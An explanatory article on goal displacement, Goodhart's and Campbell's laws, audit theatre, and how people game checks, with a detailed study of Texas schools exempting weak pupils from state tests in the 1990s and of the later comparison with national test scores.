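# Goal displacement and audit theatre: how organisations come to serve the check instead of the outcome

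## What goal displacement and audit theatre are

Goal displacement occurs when an organisation pursues a means or measure in place of the aim it was supposed to serve. Sociologists have used the term since the 1940s, first about government offices and later about schools, hospitals and firms. Audit theatre is a newer and looser term for checks that make an organisation look under control without finding or correcting the problems that matter. The two often occur together, because an organisation that expects to be checked has a reason to work on passing the check.

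A well-known example comes from English hospitals in the early 2000s, when the government wanted emergency departments to see patients within four hours of admitting them. The Independent Social Research Foundation's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* summarises Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's findings on what followed. Managers held patients in ambulance queues until they were sure that staff could see them in time. The clock did not start while a patient was still in the ambulance, so someone could wait five hours and still be recorded as seen on time. Managers also put trolleys in hallways and renamed them beds, and they drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations elsewhere for the period when performance was measured.

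An *outcome* is the result an organisation exists to produce, such as a patient who recovers, a pupil who can read or a worker who goes home uninjured. An *output* is a countable product of the organisation's work, such as a pass rate or the number of patients seen. A *process measure* records whether staff took the prescribed steps, whatever those steps achieved. A *proxy* is anything measurable that people use in place of an outcome that is hard to measure. Most outputs and process measures are used as proxies. *Gaming* means improving a measured result in ways that do not improve the outcome, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. The hospital managers did this mostly without lying.

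An *audit* is a systematic check of an organisation's activities or records against written requirements, called the *audit criteria*. In a *desk audit*, the auditor examines only documents or data, not the work itself. A *social audit* covers non-financial duties, such as safety, labour conditions or the environment.

### Why anyone settles for a proxy

Outcomes are hard to use as measures, even though measuring patients' health seems the obvious thing for the government to have done. Many outcomes appear late. A primary school's effect on its pupils' working lives shows twenty years later, after the head teacher has retired. Other outcomes are disputed. People disagree about whether prisons should deter crime or reform prisoners, and a prison that does the first may not do the second. Most outcomes also have several causes, so a job centre places more people during an economic boom even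 if it works badly.

Rare outcomes are the hardest to measure directly. If one chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance, the safer plant has a 97.5 per cent chance of running for 25 years without an explosion, and the more dangerous one still has a 78 per cent chance. Twenty-five years without an explosion is therefore only weak evidence that a plant is the safer one, and a regulator who relied on outcomes would find out that a plant was dangerous only after it exploded.

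Regulators look at maintenance schedules and training records, and school inspectors look at test results, as proxies for the outcomes they care about. This is reasonable, and it is also fairer to staff, who have more control over their work than over its outcomes. Problems start when someone has a reason to improve the proxy itself rather than the outcome.

### The idea and its authors

In *Social Structure and Anomie*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1938) described two opposite problems in how people relate goals to means. People may care so much about a goal that they will use any method that seems likely to achieve it, or activities that began as means may become ends in themselves.

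In his 1940 essay on bureaucratic structure and personality, Merton described that latter process in government offices and called it the displacement of goals. He argued that a bureaucracy needs officials who respond reliably, so it instils strict devotion to its rules. Officials who absorb this devotion stop seeing the rules as relative to any purpose. They apply them even in cases the drafters never foresaw, where the discipline that makes the office efficient in general makes it inefficient. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian-born pilot. Officials refused him American citizenship because he hadn't lived in the country for five continuous years, having left it as a member of Admiral Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica.

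The officials in Balchen's case had no bonus to gain. Later writers added rewards to the explanation. With a reward, both of Merton's extremes can occur in the same office, because staff come to treat the measure as the end and then pursue it by any available means.

In the 1970s, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, proposed two laws about this. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it should monitor. Campbell noted that people trusted the census in Chicago and suspected the vote count, although the vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had hardly any. He thought this was because jobs, money and power depended on votes, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census.

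Campbell also described a grimmer case, in which American police departments came under pressure over clearance rates, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, it seemed, some he had not committed. The pressure made the statistic less accurate and the treatment of suspects less just. Campbell conceded that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

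Goodhart's law came from monetary policy at about the same time. The British economist Charles Goodhart recounts its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several definitions of the money stock) whose relation to national income had been the most stable. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in Goodhart 2006).

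Goodhart meant his law as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. It resembles the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy become misleading. Goodhart thinks his law is a little broader because it also covers the behaviour of the authorities. Once they have set a target, they want to show that they have met it, so they may look away when the people they regulate manipulate the result.

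The most quoted version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is stronger than Goodhart's "tend to collapse", but narrower than Campbell's laws, which describe damage to the work as well as a separate loss of information. A pass rate might stop distinguishing good schools from bad ones even while pupils everywhere learned more than before, so finding out whether a check did harm requires looking at the outcome as well as the measure.

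### Decoupling and the spread of auditing

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a different reason why formal policy differs from actual work. They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. A school's curriculum office and a firm's safety committee bring legitimacy, funds and staff. Since these structures may suit the work badly, managers keep the two separate and avoid close inspection. This is called decoupling, which means a gap between formal policy and practice, or between practice and the result it should bring about.

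The latter half of that definition owes most to Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who distinguished the two gaps in 2012. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation has a rule and does not follow it, as when the manual requires a weekly inspection and nobody inspects. In means-ends decoupling, staff inspect every week, with real effort, but the inspection does not affect whether anyone gets hurt. Bromley and Powell argued that the means-ends kind was becoming more common because outside scrutiny had made it harder for organisations to ignore their own policies. An auditor who compares practice with policy can therefore close the gap between them and still leave the organisation faithfully carrying out a useless policy.

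Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described in *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors could not inspect all that work themselves, so they increasingly examined the organisation's own systems for controlling it. Power called this "the control of control". It requires the organisation to have systems that an auditor can examine, so managers write down what staff used to know, set measurable objectives, and appoint people to keep the evidence. These changes make the organisation auditable, but they may or may not improve its work.

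Critics of auditing often used universities as an example, probably because they worked in them. Strathern argued in *'Improving ratings'* (1997) that a university audit examines the institution's provision for educating students more than the education itself. In *The Tyranny of Transparency* (2000), she went further, claiming that audits appear to test how productive academics are, but everyone involved knows they test how readily the institution submits to auditing. Neither she nor Power measured whether teaching got worse. Their work explains how an audit can stop reflecting the outcome, but not how often this happens.

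### Theatre and fraud

The phrase "audit theatre" has no agreed author. It appears to follow "security theatre", which the security technologist Bruce Schneier popularised in the 2000s for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Airport checks are the usual example. Power's earlier subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, is close in meaning.

Fraud needs a false statement and someone who knows that it is false. Audit theatre needs neither. Imagine a warehouse that holds a safety meeting every month. The minutes are accurate, the signatures are genuine, and forklifts go on reversing across a walkway that nobody has ever put on the agenda. An honest auditor whose criteria require monthly meetings will pass the warehouse, and everyone will go home believing that they have done something about safety. Penalties for lying have no purchase on this, since nobody lied. (Fraud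 does find theatre convenient. Where auditors only read documents, forging a document is cheap.)

The label "audit theatre" is also easy to misapply. Every check misses something, so an audit that overlooked a fault may still have been a serious attempt to find one. Calling it theatre requires evidence that the check could not have found the problem, or that nobody would have acted on the finding.

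### The arithmetic of checked and unchecked work

In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. They explained how a check can harm an outcome even when nobody cheats and the checked work is worth doing.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between checked work, *c*, and unchecked work, *u*. Checked work might be practice in the skills that a test covers, and unchecked work might be everything else that makes a pupil want to read. The checked score equals *c*. The outcome equals the square root of the product of *c* and *u*, so both kinds of work are necessary, and an extra hour improves the outcome more when it goes to the kind that has had fewer hours.

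| Checked hours (*c*) | Unchecked hours (*u*) | Checked score | Outcome, √(*c* × *u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |

If the teacher moves from 5 and 5 to 9 and 1, the checked score rises from 5 to 9 and the outcome falls from 5 to 3. The outcome falls slowly at first. Moving the first hour lowers it by a tenth of a point, which hardly anyone would notice, while moving the last remaining hour lowers it by three points.

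The same example illustrates Goodhart's law. Suppose that before the score was rewarded, every teacher split their time evenly, but some worked eight hours and others twelve. The eight-hour teachers would have had a score and an outcome of 4 each, and the twelve-hour teachers 6 each. A statistician would have found a perfect correlation and recommended the score as a target. But the correlation depended on teachers splitting their time evenly, and making the score a target gave them a reason to stop.

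Holmström and Milgrom argue that a worker who can move time freely between tasks will spend it where the return is highest. If pay depends only on the checked task, the unchecked task gets only what the worker would do for its own sake. An employer who needs both may therefore do best with a weak reward for the checked task, or with a plain salary. This holds even when the checked task is measured accurately, because measuring it better does not reward work on the unchecked task.

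Checks can also improve the outcome. The teacher in the example already had the right balance, but one who spent 1 hour on checked work and 9 on the rest would have an outcome of 3, and pressure that moved the split to 5 and 5 would raise it to 5. Pressure can also add hours. If the original teacher now works twelve hours, with 9 on checked work and 3 on unchecked, the outcome is 5.2, slightly above the original 5. Whether a check helps depends on what people were neglecting before it and on where the extra effort comes from.

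### How the pressure reaches people

Targets make people work harder. In 1990, Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists most associated with goal-setting theory, reviewed nearly 400 studies, the great majority of which focused on the benefits of specific, difficult goals. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) start from this research and look at people who miss their goals.

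The researchers gave 154 undergraduates seven rounds of a word game, each with one minute to make as many English words as possible from seven letters. They told one group only to do their best. A second group had a goal of nine words a round, which about one person in ten had reached in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it. The students then checked their own work with a dictionary, ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine valid words, and put the workbook and answer sheet into separate sealed boxes. Those in the third group also took their own payment from an envelope of dollar bills. Each student had received a unique set of letters in an extra final round, which let the researchers match workbooks to answer sheets without learning any names, though the students believed that nobody could match them.

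| | Do your best | Goal, no payment | Goal with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Made nine words (average over rounds) | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Claimed nine words (average over rounds) | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Overstated after making exactly eight | 4 of 27 rounds | 10 of 29 rounds | 16 of 33 rounds |

Students with a goal were most likely to overstate their count when they had made eight words, one short of the goal. In the paid group, they did so in nearly half of such rounds. Students who overstated in some rounds and admitted a miss in others averaged 7.46 valid words when they overstated and 5.00 when they admitted a miss. This is probably because a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss is more painful to admit.

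Judged by the claims alone, the paid group was about 20 percentage points ahead of the do-your-best group, but its true lead was about 12. Part of the reported improvement was therefore probably real and part was made up, although the average number of valid words did not differ significantly between the groups. Most students never overstated their results. Only one took a dollar more than his or her claims allowed, though anyone could have pocketed the whole envelope. Some people who would not simply take money were thus willing to tick a false box and take the money they had claimed.

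The role of payment is less certain than it looks, because the difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not statistically significant. The difference between the unpaid goal and no goal, in the share of students who overstated at least once, was only just significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.048). *The Dark Side of Goal Setting* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2002), an earlier version of the work, gives p = 0.096 for the same comparison and calls it marginal. It also reports eight scenario studies, in which 889 people judged which of two characters was more likely to cheat. When the characters were consultants, 79.4 per cent expected the one with an unmet bonus target to lie about his hours, and 4.6 per cent expected this of the one who was merely doing his best. These studies measured people's expectations of cheating rather than actual cheating.

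The students acted alone and in secret, but in a firm a superior may give the instruction to produce a figure. Niki den Nieuwenboer, João Vieira da Cunha and Linda Treviño studied a desk sales unit, whose staff sold from the office, in a large telecommunications company. According to *Study sheds light on how, why middle managers can coerce employees* (Diepenbrock, 2017), the University of Kansas's account of the work, one of the three spent more than a year inside the unit. He shadowed salespeople for 273 days, observed middle managers for 20 and conducted 104 formal interviews.

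Senior management had set targets that the desk unit could not reach. Its salespeople lacked selling skills and spent their time on administrative work. Their managers told them to report orders as sales, although most of those orders belonged with a separate service unit. Later the staff inflated the figures further by steering customers into placing more orders with them. They also agreed to do paperwork for the company's field salespeople, who sold better, in return for claiming some of the field staff's sales as their own.

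To conceal this, managers picked which employees would meet senior executives, and urged staff at a company function to act drunk and wander off to avoid talking to them. Many employees had ethical objections, but most went along, some only because they feared dismissal. The researchers saw no manager challenge the targets. Senior management used the figures to award bonuses and allocate resources, and never checked how the unit had arrived at them. A study of one unit in one company cannot show how common such schemes are, but few researchers have observed one from the inside for so long.

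### Five responses to a check

People who face a check can respond in at least five ways. Commentators often lump these together as cheating, but they call for different remedies.

They can *shift effort* from unchecked work to checked work, like the invented teacher. Soviet factories with a production target in tonnes made the heaviest items they could, such as the largest nails, and those with a target in number of items made the smallest. The factories did produce the nails they counted. Sometimes the checker wants effort to shift, and the only way to tell whether it went too far is to look at the neglected work.

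*Choosing who or what is counted* can raise a score without any change in the work. In an American employment office, staff who were rated by their number of placements concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place. The hospital managers with the ambulance queues chose when to start counting a patient, and Kenneth Meier and John Bohte studied Texas school districts that exempted weak pupils from the state test. The evidence of this response is found among the people the figures leave out.

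Another possibility is *producing records*, where staff write the policies, minutes and training logs that an auditor will ask for, and the writing becomes a job of its own. Verna Blewett and Valerie O'Keeffe examined this pattern in safety management audits in South Australia. The records may be true, but an auditor has to leave the office and watch the work to find out whether they matter.

*Preparing only for the test* produces a real improvement in performance that does not last or does not extend beyond the test. The hospitals that brought in extra staff for the measurement period did treat patients faster during that period. In Texarkana in the 1970s, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to particular items on the final test. They defended this by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. An unannounced visit, or a different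 test of the same skill, would show how performance differs outside the original test.

Only *false reporting* requires a lie. The students who ticked the box at eight words lied, as did the sales staff who claimed their colleagues' sales. False reporting changes the report but not the work, so it can go undetected as long as nobody compares the two. Schweitzer and colleagues caught their students because they had kept the workbooks.

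## Texas school districts that exempted weak pupils from the test

A school that can influence whose scores count can raise its pass rate without reporting anything false. Texas schools had some of this influence in the 1990s, when the state rated them by the share of their pupils who passed a test. In 1998 the state tested 91.1 per cent of eligible pupils but included only 76 per cent in the ratings, according to the Texas Education Agency's *1999 Interim Report on Texas Public Schools* (1999). The rules allowed the state to leave out every category of pupil in this gap, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap was due to gaming.

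### The rating rules

The test was the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, or TAAS. Pupils in grades 3 to 8 and grade 10 (roughly ages 8 to 16) took it every spring in reading and mathematics, and those in grades 4, 8 and 10 also took a writing test. The pass mark was equivalent to answering 70 per cent of questions correctly on the October 1990 grade 10 exam, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Glossary for the Academic Excellence Indicator System 1998-99 Report*. Pupils needed to pass the grade 10 exam to graduate, but in the lower grades the results mattered mainly to the schools.

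From 1993 the state's education department gave each school one of four ratings: exemplary, recognized, acceptable or low-performing. To earn a rating, a school had to reach that rating's pass-rate threshold in each subject for all pupils together and, from 1994, for White, Hispanic, Black and economically disadvantaged pupils separately. A group counted only if it had at least 200 test-takers, or at least 30 who made up a tenth or more of the school's test-takers. Schools also had to meet standards for attendance and dropout rates, and in some years the department made allowances for improvement. The separate thresholds stopped a school from hiding one group's failure behind a good average, but they also meant that one group's mathematics results could hold down the whole school's rating.

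The thresholds below come from the Texas Education Agency's *Accountability Indicators and Standards 1994 to 2002*, and the numbers of schools come from its *1998 Comprehensive Biennial Report on Texas Public Schools*.

| Year | Exemplary | Recognized | Acceptable | Schools rated exemplary | Schools rated low-performing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 90% | 70% | 25% | 255 | 267 |
| 1996 | 90% | 70% | 30% | 394 | 108 |
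| 1997 | 90% | 75% | 35% | 683 | 67 |
| 1998 | 90% | 80% | 40% | 1,048 | 59 |

The agency published the ratings, exempted the best schools from some regulations and in most years gave money to schools that did well or improved. A low-performing school had to hold a public hearing and submit an improvement plan, and usually received a visit from a review team. If it remained low-performing, the state could send in a monitor or even install a board of managers. In Houston, districts demoted principals of low-scoring schools, the superintendent could earn a $25,000 bonus, and teachers at exemplary schools received up to $650, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texas Offers Hard Lessons on School Accountability*. *Does It Pay to Get an A?* (Craig, Imberman and Perdue, 2009) found that districts also gave their schools incentives to reach higher ratings.

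Schools neither chose nor paid the agency that rated them, so they could not seek out a lenient one, but they and their districts supplied the information it checked. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and districts sent in an answer document for every pupil, with a reason for any who had not sat the test. The agency sent review teams to 44 of the 67 schools it had rated low-performing in 1997. Another 18 had received the rating solely because of their dropout rates, and the agency gave these only a desk audit, reviewing their self-evaluations and improvement plans on paper. Only one of the 18 was low-performing again in 1998, because of its test scores. The agency took this as evidence that desk audits worked, although the dropout figures came from the districts.

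### Whose scores counted

*Tinkering Toward Accolades* (Cullen and Reback, 2006) lists seven grounds on which a pupil's score did not count towards the rating between 1993 and 1998. Four applied to pupils who did not take the test. A school could exempt pupils in special education whose disabilities were severe enough to make testing of little use, and pupils with limited English if there was no Spanish version that year. Other pupils were absent on the day or missed the test for another reason, such as illness or cheating. The remaining three grounds applied to pupils who took the test but were in special education, took it in Spanish, or had joined the district since the previous October.

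Most of these rules are easy to defend. A school that takes in a child from another district in March can hardly be held responsible for what the child knows in April, and a mathematics test in English would measure the language skills of a pupil who cannot read English, not her mathematics. Without exemptions, schools would have received lower ratings for accepting pupils who were hard to teach. To help close the language gap, the State Board of Education also adopted a plan in 1994 to develop Spanish tests for grades 3 to 6 (Texas Education Agency, 1997).

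Several of the grounds for leaving a pupil out of the rating depended on judgement. A committee that included the pupil's parents, a teacher and an administrator decided whether a child belonged in special education and whether to test them. Others depended on clerical accuracy. Until 1997 a pupil counted as new to the district unless the details on the spring test exactly matched the autumn enrolment record, so a boy enrolled as Juan Garcia in October and tested as John Garcia in spring was not counted in the rating.

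Pupils could also disappear from the figures by leaving school. According to the Texas Observer (2002), pupils who left to take the GED, a high school equivalency exam, did not take the TAAS, and the agency did not count them as dropouts.

### The arithmetic of leaving pupils out

Suppose that 75 of a school's 100 pupils would pass the test and the school needs a pass rate of 80 per cent. It could teach five more pupils enough to pass, or it could exempt seven who would fail. Exempting seven raises the pass rate to 75 out of 93, or 80.6 per cent, without teaching anyone anything more.

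If a share *p* of pupils would pass and the threshold is *T*, the school has to leave out a share 1 − *p*/*T* of its pupils, all of them failing, to reach the threshold. It can therefore leave out fewer pupils when it is close to the threshold and, for a gap of a given size, when the threshold is high. A school with 35 passes out of 100 and a threshold of 40 per cent would need to leave out 13 pupils to gain five points.

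Because ratings also depended on each subgroup's pass rate, a school could sometimes raise its rating by leaving out even fewer pupils. If a school had 300 test-takers, 40 of them Black, and 30 of those 40 would pass, the group's pass rate would be 75 per cent. If every other group had reached the 80 per cent needed for a recognized rating, this group's result alone would keep the school from getting one. Leaving out three pupils who would fail would raise the group's pass rate to 30 out of 37, or 81.1 per cent, so the school would gain the rating by omitting one per cent of its test-takers. Groups with fewer than 30 test-takers were not counted separately, so leaving out one pupil from a group of exactly 30 removed the whole group's pass rate from the calculation.

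The same arithmetic puts a limit on what exemptions could have done statewide. The share of pupils who passed every test they took rose from 56 per cent in 1994 to 77 per cent in 1998. To produce that rise by omission alone, schools would have had to leave out another 27 per cent of the pupils they had previously counted. Nothing like this happened. Cullen and Reback show that the overall share of exempt pupils rose between 1993 and 1995 and then fell, partly because the state relaxed the matching rule that had caught Juan Garcia. Exemptions could decide the rating of a particular school, but they explain little of the general rise in pass rates. (Whether pupils had learned more is a separate question, which a different test has to answer.)

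### Bohte and Meier's theory of cheating

In *Goal Displacement* (2000), the political scientists Bohte and Meier used Texas exemptions to test an explanation of why public organisations manipulate their figures. This account relies on the paper's abstract. Bohte and Meier argue that because outcomes are hard to judge, politicians and the public judge public agencies by outputs such as inspections or solved cases. Officials then have a reason to produce as many of these outputs as possible, whether or not this is the best way to serve the outcome. They treat this as a form of goal displacement and argue that it may lead to what they call organisational cheating, where an agency purposely manipulates its output figures to make its work look as good as possible.

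In Texas the output was the district's pass rate, and districts cheated by "liberally exempting certain students" from the test in the hope of raising it. Bohte and Meier found that scarce resources and extreme task demands went with more of this cheating. In a school district, these probably mean things like too little money and a large share of pupils who start far behind. The theory is that an organisation cheats when people expect more of it than it can deliver. A district without the money and teachers to get its pupils through the test may find that exempting weak pupils is the only way it can raise its pass rate. Bohte and Meier presented this as the first theory of when and why organisations cheat.

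The word "cheating" is unusual here because it normally implies that someone broke a rule. In *Accountability Games*, Manna, Moffitt and Delcourt (2012) proposed a similar study of how American states carried out the later federal school law. They included conduct that follows the letter of a law but violates its spirit, which they thought was more likely than outright lawbreaking and therefore more important to study. One of their examples was a state's decision to count a group's results only if the group was large, which is legal but leaves more pupils in groups that aren't counted.

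Bohte and Meier's finding shows where exemptions were common, but it is weaker evidence about why. Districts with few resources and demanding pupils may have had more pupils who needed exempting. A district on the Mexican border with many recent immigrants would have had a high exemption rate even if its staff had ignored the ratings. In Cullen and Reback's main sample, schools exempted an average of 31 per cent of Hispanic pupils and 21 per cent of White pupils, and language alone would produce some of that difference.

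Funding may also explain the exemptions. Texas gave districts extra money for pupils in special programmes, and Cullen had found in earlier work that this already led schools to place more pupils in special education. A poor district might do so for the money and get the exemptions as a by-product. This would produce the same association between scarce resources and exemptions even if no one had tried to improve the pass rate. Special education was also growing across the country for reasons unrelated to ratings. Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond, who compared states over time, found no link between strong accountability policies and special education rates once they allowed for existing trends.

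To show that schools exempted pupils to raise their ratings, researchers needed a case in which the effect of exemptions on ratings changed but the pupils' needs did not.

### Following the incentive

Cullen and Reback found such cases in the rating rules. They began by modelling a principal who does not know exactly how many pupils will pass. Suppose the principal of a school with 200 to 400 pupils expects 68 per cent to pass and needs 70. Results at a school that size typically vary by about 2.7 percentage points either way, so the school has roughly a 23 per cent chance of reaching the threshold without exempting anyone. If the principal exempts two or three pupils in every hundred who are nearly certain to fail, the chance rises to about 50 per cent. At a school that expects 50 per cent to pass, the same exemptions would barely raise the chance of reaching 70. The temptation to exempt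 pupils is strongest near a threshold, just as the temptation to cheat in the word game was strongest for students one word short of their goal.

Under the subgroup rules, exempting some pupils helps a school's rating more than exempting others. Suppose a school needs two groups to reach the threshold, and one has a 90 per cent chance and the other a 30 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, the school has a 27 per cent chance of the rating. Raising the stronger group's chance to 100 per cent increases the school's chance to only 30 per cent, while raising the weaker group's to 60 per cent increases it to 54 per cent. A principal who wanted the rating would therefore look for exemptions in the weaker group.

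Cullen and Reback tested this prediction on 11,026 school-years (one school in one year) between 1995 and 1998. They estimated each group's likely pass rate from the previous year's pupils, adjusted for the statewide rise in scores, because the actual pass rate would already reflect any exemptions. They then tested whether exemptions rose more in groups that were likely to fall short than in other groups at the same school in the same year. This removes the effect of anything that applies to the whole school, such as its budget or a new principal. In the more demanding version, they also compared each group's exemptions in years when it was holding the school back with those in years when it was not.

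In that version, being the group that held the school back raised exemptions by 2.3 percentage points for Hispanic pupils and 3.9 points for Black pupils, increases of about 7 and 14 per cent over their average exemption rates of 31 and 27 per cent. These estimates are at the upper end. In the version that did not compare each group with itself, both increases were only a little over one point. Neither version showed a clear increase for White pupils. Exemptions for Hispanic and Black pupils were otherwise tending to fall relative to those for White pupils, so some of the effect came from schools keeping exemptions that they would have let lapse.

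The second test looked at whole schools over time. Cullen and Reback estimated each pupil's probability of passing from the results of pupils with the same earlier score, and used these estimates to calculate the school's chance of reaching the nearest rating. They then removed the pupil whose absence would raise that chance most, recalculated, and repeated this until they had removed three per cent of pupils. Next they ran the same calculation on the same pupils, but with the following year's thresholds and the statewide rise in scores. Any change in the value of an exemption therefore came from the thresholds and the statewide rise. It could not come from a new intake with greater needs, so the test avoids the main objection to comparing rich and poor districts.

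Among schools that were near the same rating in two consecutive years, a strong increase in the incentive made a school about 11 per cent more likely to raise its exemption rate, a change from about 46 in 100 schools to about 51. An increase counts as strong here if exempting another three per cent of pupils would raise the school's chance of reaching the rating by 50 percentage points more than it would have the year before. Across all schools, including those whose nearest rating had changed, the corresponding rise was 2.8 percentage points.

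The changes were also small. The table's first column gives the average share of pupils whose scores did not count. The second shows how much more that share grew in schools whose incentive had increased, again among schools near the same rating in both years.

| Reason for exemption | Average share of pupils | Extra growth when the incentive increased |
|---|---|---|
| Special education | 14.6% | 0.23 points |
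| Limited English | 4.4% | 0.02 points |
| New to the district | 4.9% | 0.07 points |
| Absent or other | 1.4% | 0.08 points |
| All reasons | 25.3% | 0.41 points |

The average school had 351 pupils in the tested grades, so 0.41 points is one or two pupils. Only the increases for special education, for absence and for all reasons together were statistically significant. Of these, only the increase for all reasons together remained significant when Cullen and Reback allowed each school its own trend. The pattern is still suggestive, because schools have much more influence over special education and absence than over when a family moved into the district. A school can refer a struggling pupil to the special education committee, or fail to follow up with a pupil who is likely to be ill on test day.

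Cullen and Reback reported "a moderate degree of strategic behavior", but their measure probably misses some of it. Both tests look for changes in exemptions, so a school that exempted as many pupils as it could every year would look the same as one that ignored ratings. Principals also did not have the researchers' simulation, so some may have misjudged their school's position and exempted pupils when it did not help its rating. The measure may also count some legitimate exemptions as strategic, because low scores can be a proper reason to assess a child for special education, and groups below a threshold have more low scores. Cullen and Reback adjusted for the share of failing scores in each group, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

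### Deception, strain or discretion

In 1999 a grand jury indicted the Austin school district after officials at five schools allegedly changed pupil data to hide 16 low scores, the Los Angeles Times reported. Prosecutors said that officials altered pupils' identification numbers to remove their tests from the data. This presumably worked because a pupil whose number matched no enrolment record looked like a newcomer. Keller (2002) reported in *Austin Cheating Scandal Ends in No-Contest Plea, Fine* that the district pleaded no contest in January 2002 and agreed to pay a $5,000 fine. The county attorney attributed the manipulation to no more than two administrators. Sixteen scores across five schools is about three per school, which can be enough to change the result for a small subgroup.

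The agency also set up a unit in January 1996 to look into odd data from districts. In the 1997–98 school year, the unit investigated 91 schools for excessive exemptions and absences, and another 63 because their ratings depended on fewer than 40 per cent of the pupils eligible for the test. These were a small share of the more than 6,000 rated schools in Texas, and the schools investigated were not necessarily guilty, so falsified records cannot account for the pattern that Cullen and Reback found across the state.

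Self-protection under strain is closer to what Bohte and Meier had in mind. Strain in the form of fear of the state's sanctions explains rather little. For 93 per cent of the school-years in Cullen and Reback's second test, the nearest rating was recognized or exemplary, so most schools were trying to gain or keep a mark of distinction. Schools also responded no more strongly when a group's results put them at risk of the lowest rating than when those results could keep them from a higher one. Strain could still have mattered in another way. A principal in Houston might fear for her job over a rating that the state considered satisfactory, and a district with too few teachers might exempt a pupil because it could not realistically teach him enough by April.

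Most of the evidence is consistent with staff using ordinary discretion but leaning towards exemption. The increases were small and occurred mainly where staff had a choice. The state threatened to audit schools that exempted more pupils than they served in special programmes, so a school usually had to place a child in special education to claim the exemption. The paperwork could therefore be accurate. In 2000, an agency spokeswoman told Education Week that schools use discretion in deciding whether a pupil in special education is able to take the test. That is a fair description of the law, and this discretion is why the law did so little to prevent gaming. A committee might consider a boy who reads two years behind his class and whose case could reasonably be decided either way. If everyone on the committee knows which decision would help the school, they will tend to decide doubtful cases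 in the school's favour, and no single decision will look wrong.

Cullen and Reback's data show that ratings influenced exemptions but not what staff were thinking, though some surely knew what they were doing. In Florida, the economist David Figlio found that schools gave longer suspensions to low-scoring pupils who got into trouble close to the test, which is hard to explain as an innocent drift in judgement. In a later case from El Paso, the Texas Observer reported that special education exemptions at one high school rose from 7 to 31 in a single year. Such a sudden rise is also hard to explain as gradual drift, and the number of pupils with serious disabilities is unlikely to have quadrupled.

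"Cheating" is too strong a word for most of what happened in Texas, because Bohte and Meier's definition requires a purpose and a high exemption rate does not reveal one. "Gaming" fits better, because it requires only that the result improve without the outcome improving, although even this depends on the pupil. Exempting a child for whom the test was useless made the pass rate a more accurate measure of the school, but exempting one who was merely likely to fail made it less accurate, and might also have left her with a label and a kind of teaching she did not need. Cullen and Reback note that the effect on such pupils could have been good or bad.

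The remedy depends on the motive. Prosecution might deter an administrator from changing identification numbers, but it would not deter a committee from resolving an honest doubt in the school's favour. To influence those decisions, the state had to reduce what schools gained from the exemption, and in 1999 it began to count the scores of special education pupils who took the test.

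## What happened when Texas counted special education scores

Texas pass rates rose by about 20 percentage points between 1994 and 1998, and politicians called the rise the "Texas miracle". On a national test that carried no rewards or penalties, Texas pupils improved much less, and in most comparisons they improved hardly any faster than pupils elsewhere. In 1999 the state closed a well-known loophole in its ratings by counting the scores of special education pupils. Schools responded by letting fewer of those pupils sit the test.

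### Results on tests that carried no stakes

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a federal test that a sample of pupils in each state takes every few years. Each pupil answers only some of the questions and no school gets a score, so a Texas principal had nothing to gain from preparing for it. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared NAEP results with those of the TAAS, the state test.

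NAEP and the TAAS use different scales, so the gains here are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores are spread. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 for White pupils in Texas and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On the TAAS they rose by between 0.31 and 0.49, depending on the group. A gain of 0.15 moves an average pupil to about the 56th percentile of the earlier year's scores, and a gain of 0.49 to about the 69th.

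Fourth-grade mathematics was the exception. Texas gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well ahead of the country, although its TAAS gains were larger. In eighth-grade mathematics the state was only slightly ahead of the national trend. The gap between Black and White pupils also differed between the two tests. By 1998 it had shrunk on the TAAS to about half its size on NAEP, where it had grown slightly.

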